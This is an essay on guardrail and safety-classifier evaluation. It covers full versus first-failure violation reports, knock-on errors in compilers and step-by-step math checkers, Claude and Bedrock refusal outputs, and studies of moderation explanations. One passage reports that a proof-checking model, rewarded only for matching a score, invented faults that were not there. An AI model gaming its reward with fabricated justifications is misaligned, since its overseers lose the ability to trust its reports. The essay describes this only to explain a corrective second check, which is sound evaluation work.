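An average over all categories hides large differences between them. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 ranged from 0.38 to 0.78 across seven categories. Five models ranging about a hundredfold in size all did worst on the same three categories. The paper attributes this more to the categories' definitions than to model size. If so, rewriting a definition may improve the list of violated rules more than using a larger classifier.

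A guardrail's accuracy also varies by field. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on safe and unsafe texts from eight fields, and Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 was 81.6% for cybersecurity but 13.8% for code generation. A rule's absence from the list of violations is therefore much better evidence of compliance in some fields than in others.

Many comparisons don't score the list of violated rules. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reduces every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", although one of its prompts asks the classifier to list the violated categories. Zaratiana and colleagues also report F1 only for the verdict. A buyer can't tell from these results how often the named categories are right.

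Scores for lists also need careful reading. In *PL-Guard* (2025), a test of Polish safety classifiers, a multi-label classifier had a macro F1 of 36.3% for categories, compared with 66.3% for the best model. The paper suggests that much of the gap arose because the test expected exactly one category per text. It can also be unclear which list is correct. When Mo and colleagues asked three language models to label their conversations, all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories for only 62%, and people had to settle the rest.

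### How small error rates add up

Suppose a guardrail has ten rules and each has a 2% false positive rate, meaning that it wrongly flags 2% of the texts that obey it. If the errors are independent, the chance that a completely clean text gets at least one false entry is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The guardrail would wrongly block about 18% of clean texts. Lowering that to 2% would require a false positive rate of about 0.2% for each rule.

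The same reasoning applies to the whole list. If a classifier judges each of 14 categories correctly 95% of the time, the chance that all 14 judgements are right is:

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

Real errors are rarely independent, because one alarming word can trigger several rules. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard flagged the harmless fragment "Like a gun?" as violence, and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate and discrimination. The share of clean texts that get a false entry could range from 2%, if all ten rules err on the same texts, to 20%, if no two rules err on the same text. For the 14 categories, the share of entirely correct lists could be anywhere from 30% to 95%. An operator should therefore measure exact match directly instead of calculating it from the accuracy of each category.

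The false block rate is the same whether the guardrail reports every violated rule or only the first, because one false positive is enough to block the text either way. For clean texts, the reports are usually identical too. In the ten-rule example, 91% of the wrongly blocked texts have exactly one false entry, so the full list contains only the rule that would have been reported first.

The reports differ more when a text actually breaks a rule. Suppose a text breaks one of the ten rules, the guardrail always detects that violation, and the other nine rules keep their 2% false positive rate. A full list contains a false entry 17% of the time, but it always contains the true one. A first-failure report contains only a false entry and omits the true one whenever a false positive comes earlier in the order. That happens 17% of the time if the broken rule comes last, never if it comes first,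 and 8.5% of the time on average.

A clinic employee might then receive a report of a web link that isn't in her draft, when the real problem is an instruction to skip a tablet. She may reword the harmless part several times before the guardrail reports the instruction. With a full list, she could delete the instruction at once and report the link entry as a mistake. An operator who wants to disclose only one rule can reduce this problem by running every check and showing the violated rule whose check has the highest measured precision, even if it wasn't the first to fail.

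Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages break a rule, and the check for that rule catches 90 of them. With a 2% false positive rate, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 messages that obey the rule. Only 90 of the 288 flagged messages actually break the rule, a precision of 31%.

A higher threshold would remove some of these false entries but also miss more harmful requests. When Ovalle and colleagues lowered their limit on wrongly flagged safe requests from 10% to 5%, the share of harmful requests caught fell from 88.6% to 78.6%.

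### Checking whether the listed faults are real

A model can learn to give the right verdict while inventing the reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a model trained to find faults in mathematical proofs. The model listed the faults and scored the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The training rewarded it for matching an expert's score, so on a flawed proof it could earn the full reward while listing faults that didn't exist.

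The researchers then trained a second model to check whether each listed fault was real and whether the faults justified the score. They multiplied the first model's reward by the second model's rating, so the first model earned less when it invented faults. The average rating of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. These ratings came from the second model, so they are weaker evidence than a review by people would be. But the result shows that a list can improve without the verdicts becoming more accurate, so testing only the verdicts would not have detected the improvement.

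A guardrail could use a similar second check. For each entry, another model would receive the text, the rule and the flagged passage, and decide whether the passage breaks the rule. The check would run only on blocked messages, so it would add little computation when most traffic is harmless. It could remove false entries but not recover missed ones. If it removed every entry, the operator would have to decide whether to release the message.

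Missed violations can be a larger problem than false ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a language model that lists mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers checked 316 of the mistakes it listed and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. When they planted 90 mistakes in papers, the model found 60% of them.

### A test with known combinations

An operator can measure both kinds of error with texts whose violations are known in advance:

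1. Choose combinations of one to four broken rules. Four rules give 15 combinations, so a tester can cover them all. Ten rules give 385, and a sample should at least include all 45 pairs.
2. Start with clean texts and add one violation at a time, keeping each version. Two neighbouring versions then differ by a single violation.
3. Put the violations in different places. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test on financial documents, found that models most often missed errors in the middle.
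4. Ask two people to label each finished text against every rule, without telling them the intended answer. An added sentence may break a second rule by accident.
5. Include plenty of clean texts, some with alarming words in harmless contexts. With only 100 clean texts, a rule with a 2% false positive rate has a 13% chance of producing no false entries at all.
6. Run every check and record the missed and false entries for each rule, grouped by the number of violations in the text.

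The prompt should not include the expected number of violations. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six language models passages with three to seven known language errors and told them how many to find. Raising the stated number by four made the GPT and Claude models report 3.3 to 3.7 more errors in the same passages, while the two Gemini models' counts hardly changed. When told that a passage with four errors had six, GPT-4o listed one real error and five unsupported ones.

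The test should also score which rules the guardrail reports, not how many. A guardrail that misses the medicine violation and reports a link violation that isn't there still gets the count right. When Yang gave the models the true count, their scores for matching it rose by an average of 0.22, but their scores for making the right corrections rose by only 0.04.

Exact match will fall as texts break more rules, even if the violations don't interfere with each other. A guardrail that finds each violation 90% of the time would give a complete list for 90% of texts with one violation, but for only 66% of texts with four. If recall for individual rules also falls, the violations may be interfering. The table lists this and other patterns, with the cause to investigate first.

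| Pattern in the results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Recall for each rule falls as violations are added | The classifier writes labels one at a time and stops too soon |
| Lists have about the same length for every text | The prompt or its examples suggest a number |
| Two categories appear together when a text breaks only one | Their definitions overlap |
| Clean texts with alarming words get entries | The classifier reacts to single words, or the threshold is too low |
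| Verdicts are right but the named rules are wrong | Training rewarded only the verdict |
| No list ever has more than one entry | The guardrail still stops at the first failure, or the training data had one label per text |

Tests with one planted error per text can't reveal the first of these patterns. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, acknowledges that its own test has this limit. Each test note contained one planted error, while the judging system found an average of two missing facts in real notes. Planted errors were also easier to detect. The same judge scored 0.939 on them and 0.827 on a set of errors that physicians had curated. An operator should therefore add real blocked messages to the test, have people label them against every rule, and report the results for those messages separately.

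## Errors caused by earlier errors in compilers and step-by-step marking

Some reported errors exist only because of an earlier error and disappear once someone fixes it. Compiler developers have long argued about whether to report every error or only the first, and these knock-on errors are the main argument for reporting only the first. Researchers who train models to check AI reasoning have faced a similar choice. Their reasons apply to guardrails only if one broken rule can cause a report of another.

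### How one missing bracket becomes four errors

The parser is the part of a compiler that works out a program's structure. In many languages, curly brackets mark where a block of code begins and ends, and the parser keeps track of which blocks are open. The program below is in a Java-like language, where instructions must be inside a method (a named block of instructions) and methods must be inside a class. The programmer has forgotten an opening bracket at the end of line 3.

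```
 1  class Clinic {
 2      void remind() {
 3          if (late)
 4              call();
 5          }
 6          log();
 7      }
 8      void cancel() {
 9          stop();
10      }
11  }
```

Suppose the parser handles an error by skipping past the next semicolon or closing bracket and starting again from there:

1. Without its bracket, the "if" on line 3 covers only line 4. That is legal, so the parser reports nothing.
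2. The bracket on line 5 should close the "if", but it closes the method `remind` instead.
3. Line 6 is now an instruction outside any method. The parser reports the first error and skips past the semicolon.
4. The bracket on line 7 closes the class.
5. Line 8 starts a method outside any class. The parser reports the second error and skips past the semicolon on line 9.
6. The brackets on lines 10 and 11 have nothing left to close, which produces the third and fourth errors.

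The code on all four reported lines is correct. Adding the bracket on line 3 removes all four errors, and deleting the reported lines would damage the program. The first report is still the most useful. It can't be a side effect of an earlier reported error, so the program must contain a real mistake, although that mistake is three lines above the reported line.

In 2023, Ethan McCue wrote to the compiler mailing list of OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, about a student who got the error "class, interface, enum, or record expected" nine times. McCue didn't have the student's code, but a misplaced bracket can easily cause repeated errors like these, because the parser treats everything after it as outside the class.

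An early error can also hide later ones. *JCoffee* (2020), which describes a tool that uses Java's error messages to complete fragments of code, notes that the compiler detects finer-grained errors only after the programmer has fixed the higher-level ones. A programmer who fixes one mistake may therefore see more messages than before, so the number of messages is a poor measure of how many mistakes remain.

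### Ways to limit knock-on errors

The simplest remedy is "panic mode", in which the parser skips ahead until it finds something it can parse. Some versions skip to a fixed safe point, such as the next semicolon. Panic mode is fast and works for any programming language, but the parser often misidentifies its place in the program's structure when it resumes.

Another remedy is to search for the smallest repair. *Don't Panic! Better, Fewer, Syntax Errors for LR Parsers* (Diekmann and Tratt, 2018) gives the example `int x y;`, where the programmer has probably left out a comma between two variables. Java's standard compiler reports a missing semicolon before `y` and continues as if it were there, but then reports a second error because `y;` isn't a valid statement. The paper's method instead reports one error with three possible repairs: delete `y`, insert a comma or insert an equals sign.

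Their method works like this:

1. When the parser gets stuck, the method tries inserting and deleting tokens, which are the words, numbers and symbols of the program. Each insertion or deletion costs 1.
2. It collects all the cheapest repairs after which the parser can usually read at least three more tokens.
3. It checks how far each repair lets the parser continue, up to 250 tokens, and keeps those that get furthest.
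4. It applies one of these repairs and resumes parsing. If the repairs to a file take more than half a second in total, it gives up.

Diekmann and Tratt compared this method with panic mode on 200,000 Java files containing syntax errors. They also tested a version designed to choose the repairs that let the parser advance the least.

| Method | Error locations reported | Average per file | Tokens skipped |
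|---|---|---|---|
| Panic mode | 981,628 | 4.9 | 3.72% |
| Smallest repair, furthest-reaching | 435,823 | 2.2 | 0.31% |
| Smallest repair, least far-reaching | 574,935 | 2.9 | 0.41% |

All three methods read the same files, so the programmers' mistakes can't explain the differences in error counts. Panic mode reported more than twice as many error locations as the best method, and most of the extra ones were probably caused by earlier errors. Nobody knows how many real mistakes the files contained, except that each had at least one. A method could also get a low count by skipping the rest of every file after the first error, so the researchers measured how much each method skipped.

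A repair can make the code parse without being what the programmer meant. For one short, badly garbled line of Java, the method found 23,067 equally small repairs. It also searches for repairs at the point where the parser fails, which may be well after the actual mistake, as with the missing bracket in the clinic program.

A compiler can avoid repairs and report only errors that don't depend on earlier ones. Diekmann and Tratt describe a method by Helmut Richter that, after an error, checks only whether the rest of the file could be the end of some valid program. In the clinic program, it would report only line 6, because lines 6 to 11 could end a program that had one more open bracket. Every error it reports is real, but it misses some that a programmer would want to know about.

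A compiler can also limit how many messages it shows, or stop at the first error. Version 3 of BlueJ, a Java editor for beginners, showed only the first message even when the compiler produced several. Jadud (2006), who studied students using BlueJ, describes this as a teaching principle.

### "Fix the first, ignore the rest"

Many programmers deal with knock-on errors by correcting the first error, ignoring the others and compiling again. In *Fix the First, Ignore the Rest*, Becker, Murray and colleagues (2018) applied this habit to the analysis of over 21 million compiler error messages from Blackbox, a collection of data from BlueJ users. They ranked the types of message by frequency, once using every message and once using only first messages. The ranking based on all messages generally agreed with earlier published lists, but counting only first messages changed both the ranks and the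 frequencies.

Suppose 100 programs contain the `int x y;` mistake, which produces "semicolon expected" followed by "identifier expected". In another 50 programs, the programmer really has left out an identifier, which produces only the second message. Counting every message gives 150 for "identifier expected" and 100 for "semicolon expected". Counting only the first message from each program gives 50 and 100, which reverses the order. A teacher who relied on the first ranking would spend more time on the rarer mistake.

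Pritchard (2015), in *Frequency Distribution of Error Messages*, counted only first messages, worrying that a count of all messages might measure errors caused by earlier errors more than the underlying bugs. Among about 4 million first messages from BlueJ's compiler, the most common was an unknown variable name, with 702,102 cases, followed by a missing semicolon, with 407,776.

*Modular and Didactic Compiler Design with XML Inter-Phases Communication* (Navas-López, 2022) cites Becker and colleagues as reliable evidence that programmers can trust the habit of fixing the first error and ignoring the rest. But a change in the rankings of error messages shows only that first messages differ from later ones. It doesn't show how often a first message identifies the real mistake or how many real mistakes a programmer would ignore.

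Version 4 of BlueJ let users view all the error messages, but it also began compiling programs automatically in the background. *The Effects of Compilation Mechanisms and Error Message Presentation* (2020) compared thousands of users of versions 3 and 4 and found differences, some of them marked, in how often they compiled their programs and how often they succeeded. Because both changes came in the same version, the study can't isolate how seeing more messages affects beginners.

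### One reliable message or several

In 1998, a programmer on an Ada discussion group complained about compilers that produced "reams of completely spurious errors" after one real one, and said he preferred compilers that stopped at the first. Robert Dewar, one of the developers of the Ada compiler GNAT, replied in *Compiler error messages* (Dewar, 1998) that this preference was not unreasonable, but that most people would rather find more than one error each time they compile. He added that diagnosing an error and recovering from it are closely related tasks, so effort spent on recovery also improves the first message. Anyone who disagreed could use a GNAT setting that showed only one error.

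The opposing argument is that nobody needs a list of errors if recompiling is fast enough. In a discussion among compiler developers, Fernandez (1997) quoted a programmer who preferred one correct message to several doubtful ones if the "turn around time" was short enough. The programmer already ignored most C++ errors after the first. Fernandez instead recommended a technique by Norman Ramsey that reports several errors but leaves out those caused by earlier ones.

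Both sides can be right, depending on how long each attempt takes. Suppose a program has k real errors, and a full list also contains s knock-on errors that each take r seconds to read and dismiss. If every correction works, fixing one error at a time takes k − 1 more compilations than fixing them all together. With T seconds per compilation, the full list saves time when:

(k − 1) × T > s × r

If a program has three real errors and five knock-on errors, and the programmer needs 20 seconds to dismiss each knock-on error, the full list adds 100 seconds of reading and saves two compilations. It is therefore worth having if a compilation takes more than 50 seconds. With a compiler that finishes in two seconds, the programmer would do better with one message at a time.

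For a guardrail, T is the time it takes to correct a request, resubmit it and get an answer. If a person has to review each submission, T could be hours, and even a list with many doubtful entries would save time. If the guardrail answers in a second, a list full of knock-on errors would waste time, though a list with none would still save the user a few attempts.

### Marking a solution up to its first wrong step

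AI models often solve mathematics problems in numbered steps, and researchers train other models to check the solutions. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. To train a process reward model, researchers have to decide how to label the steps that follow a mistake.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their process reward model only on steps up to and including the first wrong one. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of the dataset, labelling ended at the first step a person marked as wrong, so nobody judged the rest of the solution.

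They stopped labelling at the first mistake for two reasons. First, they wanted a fair comparison with outcome reward models. For a correct solution, both kinds of training give the same information, that every step is right. For a wrong one, both reveal that there is a mistake, but the step labels also reveal where the first one is. Labelling later steps as well would have given the process reward model a further advantage. Second, stopping there kept the amount of labelling work similar for both methods. If labellers can't check the final answer, they already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct.

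This choice also suited the way they used the scores. They multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct to get the probability that the whole solution was correct. One very low step score gives the whole solution a low score, just as one broken rule is enough for a guardrail to block a message, so the checker could rank solutions without a complete list of mistakes. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, more than the outcome reward model did.

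*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of 3,400 solutions, also uses only the first error, but for a different reason. A checker must give the number of the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. If a step concludes that x = 2 when x is 3, the following steps may apply algebra correctly to the wrong number. Zheng and colleagues considered the correctness of such steps too ambiguous to label.

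Experts found it hard to agree even on the first error. Three to five experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Among the remaining solutions to the hardest set of problems, the first three experts all agreed on 47.8% of those that contained an error, compared with 80.1% of those that didn't.

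A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues examined solutions with correct final answers and found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest problems. A checker that treated everything after a mistake as wrong would reject some sound reasoning.

### Labelling the steps after a mistake

Newer AI models often notice their own mistakes and correct them, so the steps after an error have become harder to ignore. Suppose a model has to find x² + 1, given that 2x = 6:

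1. So x = 2.
2. Then x² = 4.
3. So x² + 1 = 5.
4. But 2 × 2 is 4, not 6, so x must be 3.
5. So x² + 1 = 10.

The final answer is right, and step 1 is clearly wrong. The labels for the other steps depend on the convention.

| Convention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only up to the first error | Wrong | No label | No label | No label | No label |
| Errors spread to steps that rely on them | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
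| Label only new errors as wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Excuse errors that a later step corrects | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the second convention. Its "error propagation" rule marks a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Its "error cessation" rule marks a step right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly tells its checker to label every paragraph and to mark a paragraph wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong one.

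Yang and colleagues first tested three existing checkers on solutions with correct final answers. The checkers correctly accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions without any wrong steps, but accepted 88%, 59% and 27% of those in which the model had made a mistake and corrected it.

The researchers then trained their own checker on 1.7 million examples that a language model had labelled using the two rules. Its F1 score for individual steps was 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the next best checker. When each checker chose one of 64 solutions to each problem in a standard mathematics test, the new checker chose a correct solution for 81.6% of problems and the next best for 77.8%. On a harder set of competition problems, it tied with an older checker at 26.7%. The step scores may partly reflect the choice of convention, since a checker has an advantage when the test labels follow the rules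 it was trained on. Choosing solutions is a better test, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't depend on how the steps are labelled.

Other papers use different conventions. *BioPRM* (2026), which describes a checker for laboratory instructions, labels every step but doesn't automatically mark a later step as wrong because of an earlier error, which is close to the third convention in the table. Each wrong step gets only one error type, so the labels identify every wrong step but not everything wrong with it. *OPV* (2025) follows the fourth convention and counts a step as correct if a later step accurately revises it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats a flawed step as wrong even if the model fixes the flaw and reaches the right answer.

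*ToolComp* (2025), a test of models that use tools, avoids the ambiguity by having a person correct any step they mark as wrong before the model continues from the corrected version. Every later step then has a sound starting point, but a person has to supervise the whole process.

Finding the first error was still a standard task in 2026. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), for example, evaluates checkers on two sets of solutions in which people had marked the first error. But which error comes first depends on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a checker that flags the first step without a proper justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. As training continued, the number of solutions in which the checker flagged a step before the first error marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379.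 The researchers think the different definitions explain most of their checker's shortfall on ProcessBench, though they haven't tested this.

### When one broken rule triggers another

A compiler's first error can cause later ones because the parser reads a file in order and interprets each line using the structure it has built so far. Most guardrail checks don't depend on each other like this. For the clinic's draft text message, the checks for personal identifiers, medicine instructions and the clinic's phone number all run on the same text, and none uses another's result. Deleting the patient's name fixes only the first violation, so an employee who followed the programmers' habit would ignore two real faults.

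The order of the entries is also less informative. The first failure listed may just be the one the guardrail found first, and nothing suggests that it caused the others or is more likely to be real.

Counting only first messages excludes many knock-on errors from a compiler's error total, but it mostly excludes real violations from a guardrail's total, as in the earlier example of rules A and B.

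Guardrails can still produce knock-on errors, for example when several violations share a cause. *MultiFileTest* (2025), which measures how well language models write software tests, describes "cascade errors" in which one fault, such as a missing import (a line that makes code from elsewhere available), makes many tests fail. Similarly, a shop's AI agent might enter the wrong order number when trying to exchange an item. A guardrail might then report that the order doesn't belong to the customer, that it doesn't contain the item and that the customer never confirmed this exchange. All three findings are true of the request as submitted, but correcting the order number would remove them all.

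A knock-on error can also arise when a check reads text that an earlier check has altered. Suppose the clinic's guardrail masks personal identifiers before running its other checks, and an employee writes: "Your blood test is on Tuesday at 9. Questions? Call 5550199." The first check mistakes the phone number for a patient's record number and replaces it with a placeholder. The last check then finds no phone number and reports a violation of rule 4. The employee can see the number in her draft, and retyping it would produce the same two errors. The first error is an ordinary false positive, while the second is a knock-on error because the check for rule 4 works correctly on the text it receives.

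In this case, a first-failure report would be more helpful than a full list because it would list only the check that caused the trouble. Running the last check on the original text would be better still, because it would also keep the knock-on error out of the log.

A developer can look for such links by correcting one violation at a time and running every check again. If correcting violation A also removes violation B, but correcting B leaves A, B probably depends on A. If correcting either one removes both, they probably share a cause. Each correction should be as small as possible, because deleting a whole sentence could remove two unrelated violations and make them look connected.

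Once the links between checks are known, the guardrail can run every check except those that depend on a failed one. The log can keep every entry, while the report to the user groups entries with the same cause under the correction that would remove them all, such as "check the order number".

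## What to tell the developer or user whose request was blocked

Once a guardrail has a reliable list of broken rules, its operator has to decide how much of the list to show. A developer who builds an application on someone else's model can change code, prompts and sometimes the rules, while a customer using that application can usually change only the wording of a request. Claude and Amazon Bedrock both send their reports to the developer, who decides what the customer sees.

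### One category from Claude

Anthropic's recent Claude models include safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives a sample refusal, shown here in shortened form:

```
stop_reason:  refusal
explanation:  This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm.
category:     cyber
```

The five categories are "cyber" (help with cyberattacks), "bio" (help with biological harm), "frontier_llm" (help with developing competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning) and "general_harms" (other parts of the usage policy). If a refusal doesn't fit any named category, the category and the explanation are both null (empty). Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value, so developers shouldn't expect a reason to arrive later. The wording of the explanation can change, so software should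 act on the category and only display the explanation.

How much a developer can fix depends on the category. For "reasoning_extraction", the documentation lists likely causes, such as a prompt that tells the model to fill in a "thinking" section before it answers. That instruction may be in a tool description that the customer never sees. The developer can ask the model for a short explanation of the answer instead.

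A developer who receives "cyber" learns much less. The sample has no field for the offending passage, and in a long conversation the cause may be an earlier message. Anthropic advises developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the refusal, or to clear the conversation. A developer who can't identify that message has to guess or clear everything. The category field holds only one value, so it can't show that a request broke two policies. If the value is null, the developer doesn't know the policy area either.

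Anthropic warns that the category can also be a false positive, because harmless work can trigger four of the five categories, all except "reasoning_extraction". Rewording a harmless request may not help, because it contains nothing harmful to remove. The main documented remedy is to send the same request to another Claude model. An optional setting does this automatically and uses the category to choose the model, so a single category can be useful even when the developer has nothing to correct.

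### Every detected item from Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock returns a list. In an example from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), a user called Zaid asks which car brand is reliable. The guardrail prohibits the topic of cars and masks names. Its response contains a prewritten refusal for the user and, in simplified form, these two entries for the developer:

```
topic:          Cars            BLOCKED
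personal data:  NAME  "ZAID"    ANONYMIZED
```

Both rules matched, but only the topic caused the block. If Zaid deleted his name and asked again, he would get the same refusal. A developer who shows users a list of "violations" should therefore check the action next to each entry and leave out faults that the guardrail corrects by itself.

By default, the response includes only what the guardrail detected. If the developer sets the output scope to "FULL", it also includes entries for things the guardrail looked for and did not detect. AWS's *apply-guardrail* lists the fields. Filters for harmful content give a confidence level from "none" to "high" and the strength that the developer chose for the filter. Checks on whether an answer is relevant and supported by its source give a score and a threshold. For an answer that passed, the extra entries might look like this (the values are invented):

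```
violence:   confidence NONE                   detected: false
grounding:  score 0.72    threshold 0.70      detected: false
```

The second entry is useful for debugging because the answer only just passed, and a slightly different answer might fail. The default response would not show this.

The full setting doesn't cover word filters or custom text patterns, so if the response has no entry for one of those checks, a developer can't be sure it ran. The response also includes a count of how much text each type of policy processed. In one AWS sample, the count is one for topics and zero for word filters, which suggests that no word filter ran. Google Cloud has a separate field that shows whether all, some or none of the filters ran, which is easier to interpret.

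Bedrock's customers configure and operate their own guardrails, so a Bedrock developer can fix a topic that is too broad or a filter that is too strict. A Claude developer can fix much less, because Anthropic's classifiers enforce Anthropic's rules, which the developer must follow. The two services therefore differ in who receives the detail as well as in how much they give.

Bedrock's end users see only the prewritten refusal unless the developer passes on more. That refusal can give a reason, as in another AWS example, where a user who asks about investing for retirement is told that the assistant can't give fiduciary advice (advice from someone with a legal duty to act in the client's interest). But if the developer used the same message for every rule, a user blocked for an insult would also read about fiduciary advice. A prewritten refusal should give a reason only if the guardrail has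 one rule or the developer's code uses the list of violated rules to choose the message.

### Explanations for removed Reddit posts

The largest studies of whether giving people reasons helps them comply come from Reddit, where moderators and bots remove posts that break a community's rules and sometimes tell the user why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for automating them.

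A moderator in a MetaFilter discussion of the paper (2019) said that explaining every removal could reduce removals by 20%, but objected that this wouldn't reduce the workload. That objection matters little for a guardrail, which can produce the explanation automatically. Another participant raised the more serious problem that moderators may explain a removal only when they expect the poster to take it well, and those posters might have behaved better anyway.

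Users often don't know why their content was blocked. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Of these, 37% didn't understand why, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

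A newer study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu followed about 10,000 users in 40 communities. Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* that users broke fewer rules after a removal, and improved more when they had received an explanation or guidelines. This too is an association, and moderators' choices about whom to inform could explain part of it.

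Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, compared different kinds of explanation across 11.8 million examples from 2021 to 2025. They estimated the probability that each user complied, meaning that the user neither largely stopped posting nor kept breaking rules. Users were most likely to comply after explanations from bots, with a probability 4.5 percentage points higher than for individual moderators and 7.8 points higher than for shared team accounts. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new, which are easier to fix than harmful content, but compliance was also higher for bots within each type of violation.

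Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more repeat violations, while messages that explained causes were associated with fewer. The association with length was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a long justification makes the intervention seem more serious and provokes defiance. Moderators may also write more to people they expect to cause trouble. A long message about one rule isn't the same as a list of several rules, so the finding supports keeping each entry short but doesn't show that leaving entries out would help.

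### Explanations for chatbot refusals

Studies of chatbots can assign explanations at random, which removes the problem of moderators choosing whom to inform. But these studies mostly measure how people feel about a refusal rather than whether they then send an acceptable request.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people gave 3,840 ratings of prewritten answers to requests, such as one for classic jokes. The researchers varied the type of answer and had each participant act out harmless motives for some requests and harmful ones for others. Participants rated refusals with a reason somewhat higher than bare refusals, especially for transparency. They preferred partial help, which gave general information without usable detail and lowered ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Full answers scored best whatever the motive, so an operator can't judge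 a guardrail by satisfaction alone. All participants were in the United States, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they kept to their assigned motives.

An explanation may also help less when refusals are common. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 answers each, of which none, two or four were refusals. Some refusals included a short reason, either that the system hadn't found enough information or that the information conflicted. The table gives average satisfaction with refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5.

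| Refusals among 18 answers | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase for four refusals was not statistically significant. Even the best figure is low, and people preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate. The reasons given in the study were about missing knowledge, not broken rules, and participants couldn't correct anything and try again. Still, if each extra refusal reduces the benefit of giving a reason, that is an argument against reporting only the first broken rule, because a user whose request broke three rules would receive three refusals in a row.

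How a message assigns blame could also matter. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 16 models' refusals of harmful requests by whether they gave no reason, claimed a lack of ability, cited the model's own rules or judged the request to be wrong. Most of the models usually judged the request to be wrong. Li and colleagues warn that such wording may shame or provoke users, though they didn't measure users' reactions. The warning is especially relevant to false positives, because telling an innocent user "this message is irresponsible" is an insult. A message such as "This message appears to contain a record number" instead gives the user a claim to check.

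These studies compare giving a reason with giving none, or one kind of message with another, but none compares naming one broken rule with listing them all. An operator could run that comparison by randomly assigning blocked users to see one rule, up to four rules or every rule. The operator should measure how many users eventually pass, how many give up and how often they delete something harmless. Texts that break only one rule need a separate analysis, because all three groups would see the same report. These texts are probably the majority, as they were among the unsafe conversations in Mo and colleagues' test.

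### Principal reasons in US credit law

US lenders already have to explain automated denials. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. According to the text on BankersOnline, a site for bank staff, a lender can't cite only its "internal standards or policies" or say only that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score. A guardrail message that gives only "content policy" as the reason would fail the same test if the law applied to it.

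The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't fix a number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This is a regulator's judgement, and the commentary cites no experiment for it. The notice must still include every scored factor that was a principal reason for the denial. The lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

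The commentary also describes a way to select the reasons. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The lender may instead use the average for all applicants. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
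|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Income | 31 | 32 | 1 |

A lender might report the first two or three factors and leave out income, which hardly affected the result. Some factors, such as a past bankruptcy, may lead to denial whatever the other scores are. If one of these caused the denial, the lender must name it.

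Lenders may also stop reviewing an application early. If it fails automated scoring, the lender can deny it without having an employee look for further weaknesses, but the reasons given must come from the scoring. If it passes the scoring and an employee then rejects it, the reasons must come from the employee's review. In both cases, the applicant is entitled to an accurate account of the decision, but the lender doesn't have to search for every possible fault.

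The limit of about four reasons doesn't fit guardrails well. Points on a credit application add up, so an applicant who greatly improves her payment history may be approved even if she keeps the same old car. In most guardrails, each broken rule is enough to block a text, like an automatic reason for denial, so a user who corrects four of five violations will be blocked again.

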